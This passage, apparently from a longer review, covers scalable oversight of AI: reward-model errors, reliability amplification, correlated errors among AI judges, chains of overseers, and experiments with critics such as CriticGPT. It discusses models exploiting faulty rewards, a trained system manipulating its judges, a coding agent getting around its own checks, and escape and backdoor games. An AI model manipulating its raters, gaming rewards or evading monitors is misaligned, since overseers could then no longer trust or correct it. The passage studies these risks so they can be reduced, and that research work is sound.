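Experiments with automatic rewards partly support this worry. Gupta and Joshi report that one model still reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. A different experiment used wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes, which is closer to what an assistant built from the same network might supply. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and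 by 9.8 points when all were. These losses are not clearly larger than those from random errors, but a statistical correction designed for random errors failed on the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate.

### Optimising against a flawed reward model

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it favours answers that the reward model overrates. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength β, the best possible result under the combined objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that raters regularly missed, and the reward model scores those answers one point above the rest, which all score the same. Flawed answers would then grow from 0.1% of the output to about 13% with β = 0.2, or about 96% with β = 0.1.

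Repeating the process with the weaker setting is no safer. If the developer starts the next round from the new model, measures the penalty from that model and uses a reward model with the same fault, a second round at β = 0.2 raises the flawed share from 13% to 96%. In the earlier formula, r is then far above 1.

Real training may stop well short of this optimum. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a reward error has a negligible effect if it concerns only answers that the starting model produces very rarely. The maximum probability their proof allows for these answers shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Errors are also usually harmless if the overrated answer still scores below the model's initial average.

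Some scoring errors can help training, which can get stuck on mediocre answers that the model produces often. A reward model that wrongly gives these answers low scores may speed up progress towards better ones. This suggests that a rater who wrongly rejects a mediocre answer may do less harm than one who wrongly approves a common bad answer. Inherited errors are a particular concern here, because the new model already produces them more often.

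The proofs use a simplified model that answers a single prompt and is trained with exact rather than sampled updates. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. Measures of reward-model accuracy that accounted for the likely harm of each error usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted it only weakly.

The effect of an error also depends on whether training can find a way to trigger it. In one set of controlled arithmetic tasks described by Gupta and Joshi, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that a checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to which outcome to expect.

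### Reliability amplification

In October 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to reduce errors between rounds. He meant it to support a wider scheme, described in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). In that scheme, a person breaks a large task into smaller pieces, copies of the current AI solve the pieces, and developers train the next AI to do the whole task directly. They then repeat the process with larger tasks. OpenAI tested the scheme on five toy problems, using an algorithm in place of the person, and got results comparable to ordinary training on correct answers.

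Using many copies makes the system more capable but less reliable, because a failure in any part can make the whole system fail. To reduce this risk, Christiano suggested giving the same decision to three copies. They discuss it, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals they approve. If one copy fails, the other two can outvote it.

The arithmetic resembles that of a majority vote among three copies. If each copy fails with probability p and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³. This reduces a 5% error rate to about 0.7%. If all three always fail together, the error rate stays at 5%. If 2 of the 5 percentage points are fully shared errors and the rest are independent, voting leaves an error rate of about 2.3%, nearly all of it from shared errors.

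Voting raises the error rate on questions that the copies usually get wrong. A 60% error rate becomes about 65%, even if the copies fail independently. An average error rate of 5% could come from a 60% error rate on one question in twelve and no errors on the rest, in which case voting would raise the average to 5.4%. A reader of Christiano's proposal raised this objection. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, called security amplification.

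His proposal assumes instead that a copy has a small chance of being bad whatever the input, and that good copies can recognise good proposals at least slightly better than chance. Recognising them is hard when a question has many acceptable answers. For example, if there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that choose different good answers cannot agree, voting cannot reduce the 1% chance of picking the bad one.

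The copies must have similar abilities too, since a much more capable bad copy could persuade or outmanoeuvre the others. On long tasks, the three copies may also each start with a different plan. Choosing one copy's plan gives up the protection of the vote unless the others understand the plan well enough to continue it. Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the task.

Whether the process improves depends on how reliable the copies are at the start. Suppose every increase in capability combines ten copies, any of which can spoil the result, and a three-way vote follows. If failures are independent, an initial error rate of 1% rises to 9.6% when the copies are combined and falls to 2.6% after the vote, so the system ends up less reliable than it started. An initial rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and falls to 0.03%. The break-even point is roughly one error in 300. Christiano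 expected real votes to cut errors by some constant factor rather than by this ideal amount. He thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the gains in capability and reliability would outweigh the losses. He wrote that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if reliability amplification did not work well.

### How often language models share errors

Voting and checking both depend on judges making different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and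 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models in general. Some wrong options are probably more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong option more often than under the random-choice baseline. Shared errors are still a problem for a developer who wants one model to check another, because both can miss the same plausible mistake.

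Kim and colleagues found, as expected, that an AI judge tends to overrate models that are less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same wrong answer itself.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how similar two models are, adjusted for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The basic calculation divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible, which here is 18 percentage points, so models that agree on 91% of questions would score 0.5. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities the models assign to answers.

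AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 across nine judges. This is partly because better models resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

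Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. When they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved less if the two made similar errors. These are correlations, so they do not show that similarity caused the smaller gains. But they suggest that choosing a more capable assistant may not make its errors more independent of those of the model it checks.

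*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. Under the correction for correlated raters used earlier, the nine counted as only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those cases could be mistakes in the reference labels, but the judges also shared a tendency to wrongly answer "contradiction", which accounted for half of the errors on those items.

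A correlation of 0.39 would remove most of the benefit of the three-way vote. If each judge is wrong on 5% of items, any two are wrong together on about 2.1%, so a majority vote is wrong at least that often. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated errors, the majority vote is wrong on 3.9% of items, compared with 0.7% for independent judges. None of these studies measures how often human raters share errors with their assistants, which is the figure that matters most for assisted rating.

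### Objections to the wider scheme

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the whole approach in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. His most basic objection is that a system made of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy. Many well-meaning people could each carry out one small step of a calculation without any of them understanding what the calculation was for, so their good intentions would not affect the result.

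Christiano agreed that good parts are not enough to keep a system from being harmful. He argued that particular optimisation pressures make systems harmful, and he hoped to combine agents without introducing those pressures. There was also disagreement about whether people can divide difficult intellectual work into small pieces that they still understand, which Christiano wanted to settle by experiment.

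Yudkowsky also asked how quickly the guarantees disappear when each AI imitates the previous system imperfectly. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but he thought exact imitation would be harder to achieve than superhuman ability. An imitation that merely looks right to a human judge could contain any flaw the judge cannot detect, and the next AI would imitate a system built from such imitations.

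Christiano replied that he did not rely on exact imitation. He wanted a more capable overseer that could see some of the weaker system's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations where a system would behave worst. He accepted that both were hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced the approach was doomed. He had also become pessimistic about one of his earlier ideas, training a very large group of models and comparing their predictions. Yudkowsky had estimated that this could make the system a million times slower, and Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would be unacceptable.

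They agreed on a danger closer to ordinary RLHF. Yudkowsky expected that a system trained to win its judges' approval would learn to manipulate them if it was much smarter than they were. Christiano accepted that amplification works only if developers can avoid that kind of optimisation. In the comments on the forum version of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he added that the gap between the system and its judges need not be large, since developers could use a system nearly as smart as the new one to guide its training. He also wrote there that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. Two years earlier, he had predicted good demonstrations within a year or two.

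### Chains of overseers

A chain of overseers builds on Christiano's point about small gaps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculate the chance that every step works.

Each step can be modeled as a game between an overseer and a stronger system trying to defeat it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, for its skill at this game. If the stronger system's rating is D points higher, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). This probability is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

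More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, because overseeing is easier than escaping. The target system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and game skill rises point for point with general ability. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time, which is the highest chance for any number of steps. With eight steps, the chance falls to 27%.

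Engels and colleagues estimated the real relationship between general ability and game skill by having language models play four games. They then calculated the best chance of success when the target system is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
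| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate would be right half the time, so the result there is less encouraging than it looks. Longer chains helped most in games where overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, because stronger models improved more at writing working backdoors than overseers did at finding them.

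These figures describe whether a whole chain of oversight succeeds, not the error rate in a set of labels. They assume that one failed step makes the whole chain fail, whereas the earlier formula lets a later rater correct an inherited mistake. The harsher assumption makes sense for a deceptive system that passes a check and then becomes the next overseer, but probably not for a simple mistake such as a wrong date. Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if a developer repeats the whole process and any failure is permanent. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of avoiding failure every time drops below half after seven repetitions.

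The experiments tested only single steps, and the results for chains were calculated by assuming that the steps are independent. Strengths and weaknesses shared across steps could change those results considerably. If four steps each have a 76% chance of success, all four succeed 33% of the time when they are independent, but 76% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. The models were also prompted to play a part, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

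## Experiments in which AI critics point out faults to raters

The calculations so far used an assumed catch rate. Experiments with critics, the assistants that write critiques, come close to measuring it. Researchers show some raters a list of possible faults, leave others to work alone, and compare what the two groups find.

### A critic for summaries

OpenAI based its 2022 case for assistance on an experiment of this kind. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The model learned by imitating about 15,000 critiques written by paid raters. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game.

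Raters then had to list every fault they could find in a new summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. The assisted raters listed about 50% more faults. Unassisted raters found a fault in 54% of the summaries the model had written and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted raters found a fault in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The assisted raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, which could mean the critiques were good or that raters accepted them too easily.

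To check this, the researchers used summaries in which human writers had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. Unassisted raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and assisted raters found it 45% of the time. The writers also judged whether the raters' critiques were valid, and accepted 73% of those from unassisted raters and 71% of those from assisted raters. Assisted raters wrote more critiques overall, both valid and invalid. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

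In an earlier test, raters who saw eight critiques of a summary listed an average of 1.31 faults, compared with 0.74 without critiques, and spent about 6.3 minutes per summary either way. In the main experiment, most of the extra faults were minor, and most were omissions from the summary.

It is also unclear how much finding more faults improves raters' choices between answers, which RLHF usually relies on. Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on this task, counting a choice as correct if it matched the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made raters' choices significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques improved accuracy only slightly, within the margin of error, although raters chose faster.

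### Faults that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can only help with faults that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues also trained their critique-writing model to estimate the probability that a summary had any fault. They then had the model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them. One was to pick the summary with the lower estimated probability of a fault, and the other was to pick the one that drew the less severe critique, as judged by a person. The estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, so the model seemed to detect some faults that it did not describe. The gap was about the same in larger models.

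Some of this gap may not come from hidden knowledge of particular faults. The model might, for example, recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries often contain mistakes. The gap also depends on the task. Critiques led to better choices than estimates when the task was adding six-digit numbers or answering multiple-choice reading questions, perhaps because a perfect checker threw out the false critiques.

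A rater should not take the lack of a critique as evidence that an answer is sound, because the same network may assign the answer a high probability of being faulty and still fail to write a useful critique.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic for computer code instead of summaries, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer in code, quotes suspicious lines and comments on each.

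Training began with contractors inserting subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. In the paper's example, a user wants a function that makes a list of n separate lists, and the contractor changes the code so that it repeats the same list n times. The result looks right at first, but changing one list changes all of them. Contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also had to run an existing critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

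The same contractor then compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. They score each critique from 1 to 7 on overall quality and on several specific questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem. OpenAI then trains a reward model on the overall rankings and optimises the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

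The last step is a search, which takes place each time someone uses the critic. The search program makes the critic quote another passage and comment on it, tries four continuations, and keeps the two with the highest reward scores. It repeats this until it has produced 28 critiques, and then chooses the one with the highest total:

total = reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

The bonus for each quoted passage controls how long the critique is. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6.

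### Why planted bugs give firmer labels

Suppose a contractor is rating a critique of ordinary code, and the critique warns that a function will fail under rare conditions. The contractor may not know whether this is true, or whether the code contains a worse bug that the critique missed. If the code contains a planted bug, the contractor knows about at least one serious fault and can easily check whether the critique mentions it.

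Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs performed far worse in automatic evaluations by GPT-4, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent labels caused this.

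Planting a bug does not show whether the critique's other complaints are real, so labels for invented faults remain less certain. Planted bugs were also more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than the mistakes that models make on their own. Before the search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Contractors also cannot plant faults that none of them recognises.

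The results on planted bugs differed from the summary study's findings about detection and description. OpenAI trained separate models to judge whether someone had altered a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore describe faults that a model trained only to detect them misses.

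### What contractors gained from the critic

The contractors who tested CriticGPT came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Contractors who had CriticGPT's help started with its critique already filled in. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and added their own less often.

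Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing their source. On natural errors, meaning mistakes that ChatGPT had made without anyone planting them, they gave these preferences:

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted contractor | 62.8% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT against an unassisted contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

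A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The sample is small enough that the 60.4% could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 65%, so the table does not show whether adding a person to the critic made the critiques better or worse overall. The sample also contains only natural errors that an earlier rater had caught, not the ones raters miss. On planted bugs, which are harder to find, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

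OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people using CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is a preference rate and does not directly measure how often either group judged the code correctly.

In more detailed ratings, contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than unassisted contractors, but not more complete than CriticGPT alone. Unassisted contractors invented the fewest faults, CriticGPT alone invented many more, and assisted contractors fell in between. At a given level of completeness, assisted contractors made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone.

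The person therefore seems mainly to have filtered the critic's comments. That is valuable, but if raters mostly keep or delete what the critic wrote, they will often overlook serious faults that the critic missed.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why unassisted contractors did worse than the critics. Most importantly, the contractors wrote shorter reviews. They also sometimes lacked the necessary specialist knowledge, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. A developer might partly fix the first problem without AI by paying for longer reviews.

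### Completeness against invented faults

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, but also to invent one. McAleese and colleagues found this pattern throughout their project. By changing the bonus in the search, they could vary the average number of passages CriticGPT quoted from two to five. Quoting more passages made its critiques more complete but also added false complaints.

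The best setting depends on how often raters believe false complaints. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers contain a serious flaw, and a critic raises the share that raters catch from 27% to 45%, as in the summary experiment. Raters would catch 90 more flawed answers. But if false complaints also led raters to mark down more than 90 of the 9,500 good answers (just under 1%), the total number of wrong labels would rise.

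OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing faults the critic invented, but does not say how often. McAleese and colleagues write that they do not know which balance between catching real faults and inventing false ones would help RLHF most. To find out, they would have to collect separate training data and train a separate model at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

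OpenAI later faced the same choice with a tool that reviews code for software engineers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, estimate the value of showing a comment as follows:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a bug that would take up an hour is worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would take up only ten minutes, the comment needs a 75% chance.

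Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. For the automatic checks that supply rewards during training, they prefer to accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes. A critic for raters needs to both limit false alarms and catch most mistakes, because a person reads its comments and the resulting label goes into training.

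### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly tasks that did not involve code, that a first rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

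The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so the fourfold difference between them may not reflect better detection. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and McAleese and colleagues do not report how many that was. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and an unassisted second rater would mark down 60 of them. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, reviewers could mark down 24% of the flagged answers without finding anything that the unassisted rater would have missed. If the critic flags all 1,000, reviewers would mark down 240, and none of the difference would be due to which answers the critic selected.

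Using the flags to choose which answers to check would still be useful. In the first case, the 250 flagged answers include 60 bad ones, while a random 250 would include about 15. But a developer could get this benefit without showing anyone the critique.

Persuasion could also explain part of the gap. The 24% counts cases in which a reviewer agreed with the critique, and no independent reference label was available to check whether the reviewer was right. Two further tests would help to separate the explanations. Giving the flagged answers to second raters without the critiques would show how much of the gap comes from selection. Giving raters convincing but false critiques of answers known to be good would test how easily they are persuaded.

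### A test with known right answers

OpenAI ran one experiment in which it could measure accuracy directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution from an early critic model, which was about the size of GPT-4 and did not use the search step. The critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy.

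McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was lopsided. They had to generate many attempts to find wrong solutions that could fool a person, but the critic got only one try at each solution. A stronger critic, or one with more computing time, might have helped. Reinforcement learning can create a similar imbalance, though, because it also tries many answers and favours those that raters are likely to approve. This experiment had the most reliable reference labels, so its result is a reason to be cautious about the more favourable preference figures.

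### From better critiques to better models

Assisted rating is meant to train a better model, but the CriticGPT study did not test whether it does. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would train one model on labels from assisted contractors and another on labels from unassisted ones, then compare the code the two models write. Because of the cost, they did not run this comparison and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

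They also warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones, which could make RLHF less effective. For instance, if most contractors accept a critic's regular objection to a safe coding style, the next model will learn to avoid that style, even though each contractor caught more real bugs than before.

The source of the critic's training data adds to this concern. The same pool of contractors planted the bugs, ranked the critiques, and received the critic's help. Saunders and colleagues also trained their critic on data from the raters it later assisted, and described this as a way of getting raters to be more careful. It may well work for lapses of attention, because the critic can point out something that a tired rater missed but colleagues usually notice. It is less likely to correct a misunderstanding that most of the pool has, because the critic would then make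 the same error as the rater.

Some evidence from another field links the quality of critiques to the quality of the trained model. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted detailed descriptions of about 4,000 videos. Trained people critiqued each draft, the model revised it, and the people adjusted their critiques until the description was accurate. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-VL, on the drafts, critiques and revisions, and it outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro at the task.

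When Cen and colleagues varied the critiques, the trained model's performance depended on how accurate and complete the critiques were, and on whether they were specific about how to fix the problem. This suggests that both missed faults and invented ones can affect the final model. However, people wrote the critiques and the AI did the drafting, which reverses the roles in CriticGPT, so the experiment does not test whether a model improves when its raters get help from an AI critic.

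In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. Eighteen months later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were explaining why their code reviewer needed additional features, such as access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code. Their remark doesn't show whether OpenAI's raters ever worked with a critic.

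In everyday use, authors changed their code after 53% of the newer reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same model powers both the coding agent and the reviewer, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far. But these figures measure only how often authors acted on comments, and they don't count bugs that both the author and the reviewer missed.

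### Newer experiments with critiques and counterarguments

In a small study with 32 participants, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether critiques help people judge work that they find difficult. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from mathematics and English exams after reading two AI solutions. In other conditions they also saw AI critiques of the solutions, or those critiques together with further critiques of them. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly:

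| Exam and AI model | Solutions only | With critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Wen and colleagues find the results promising because people usually scored higher than the AI whose work they were reading. The benefit of the critiques is much less clear. The percentages are consistent with 64 answers per cell, so adding critiques changed the number of correct answers by +2, +1, +5 and −2. Accuracy across all four settings rose from about 62% to 64%, and the extra layer of critiques did not improve it further.

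Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a related form of help by giving participants an argument for each of two possible answers. One of the arguments always opposes the AI's preferred answer, so it works much like a critique. The 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that its first answer was right on exactly 75% of them. Half of the participants read the two arguments before talking to the AI, and the other half went straight to the conversation.

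People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments helped on questions where the AI was wrong. People who read them also moved less towards the AI's answer during the conversation, but the experiment did not detect that they held back mainly when the AI was wrong. Their final probability estimates were worse on a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes.

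If a critique makes raters more doubtful about every answer, they will catch more errors but also reject more good answers. In an experiment that uses only wrong answers, this lower trust can look like better detection. Measuring both effects requires a mix of right and wrong answers, preferably in realistic proportions.

Some recent work tests AI judges without a human rater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate mainly as a direct source of reward labels, and cites critics' tendency to invent problems as a reason they remain imperfect aids for people. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks AI judges to compare two machine-learning research proposals that differ only by a planted flaw. Frontier models miss many of the flaws, and their verdicts change with the order of the proposals. They also favour specific details and conventional methods, even when those are the flaw.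 Real proposals are probably harder to judge, because they can have several interacting weaknesses and do not come with an almost identical sound version for comparison.

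## Experiments on what to show raters and which items to give them

A critic such as CriticGPT shows the rater possible errors in an answer. A developer can also show the rater other help, such as evidence or a suggested verdict, or have an AI rater label the easier items and leave the rest to people. Jain and colleagues tested both ideas on fact-checking at Google DeepMind, and two later studies tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks.

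### Sending the AI's uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters had to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference label. The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

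In the first wave, 475 raters worked without AI help and gave about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was correct on 80.6% of sentences (84.7% according to an appendix). The AI rater, which searches the web and votes over many runs, was correct on 87.7%.

A developer who had to choose between the AI and the human raters would choose the AI. However, the AI's accuracy fell sharply on sentences where its runs disagreed, and people's fell less. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

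The AI got about 169 of the 280 sentences right and people got about 200. Those 30 extra correct labels raise the overall accuracy across all 1,918 sentences by 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. Routing also saves a lot of labour, since people rate only 15% of the sentences.

The method cannot correct mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 that people saw, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

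### Comparing what raters see

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with no help at all. Each condition had its own group of about 72 raters, who worked only on sentences where the AI was relatively unsure. The displays combined search results, selected quotations, written reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score in different ways. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences, for three of the conditions:

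| Display | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is not a reported figure, but follows from the other two in its row.

Reasoning and verdicts helped raters a great deal when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The harm from this over-reliance nearly cancelled out the benefit, so neither effect is visible in overall accuracy. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy, although one significant result among nine comparisons is weaker evidence than one from a single comparison.

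The AI may have found useful evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Jain and colleagues point out that they divided the sentences by the AI's final verdict, not by whether its evidence was sound. Evidence from an unreliable page could still mislead raters.

Other displays had smaller effects. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning caused some over-reliance, while a verdict alone had no clear effect. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference. Another group of raters saw two full arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This group's accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters. The arguments caused no over-reliance, but they also didn't help when the AI was right. They were twice as long as the next longest display, so many raters may have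 ignored them. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

The best display depends on how often the AI is wrong. Raters shown evidence alone had a catch rate of 64% and a false correction rate of about 21%. Raters shown reasoning and verdicts had a catch rate of about 45% and a false correction rate of 14%. If those rates stayed the same on other sentences, reasoning and verdicts would leave fewer errors whenever the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. But routing sends raters the sentences where the AI is least reliable, and on these 280 sentences it was wrong 39.5% of the time. A developer who tests a display on ordinary items and then uses it after routing could therefore choose the wrong one.

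Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided raters did better with the bonus on sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). But the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Among raters offered the bonus, evidence raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

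Raters took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it, and search results slowed them down most. All of the labour saved in this study came from routing.

### The effect of practice

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 raters and allowed people from the earlier experiments to take part again. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

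Showing raters evidence may not fully explain the last two points. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, when the task was new, while many of the raters who saw evidence may have done the task before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could partly explain the high accuracy.

A third wave, with about 470 raters in each condition, supports this explanation. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly more than raters in the second wave had scored with evidence. Some of this improvement may be because raters who found the task hard did not return.

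These more experienced raters gained nothing measurable from evidence. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The table shows the accuracy across all 1,918 sentences when the human majority labelled the 280 and the AI labelled the rest:

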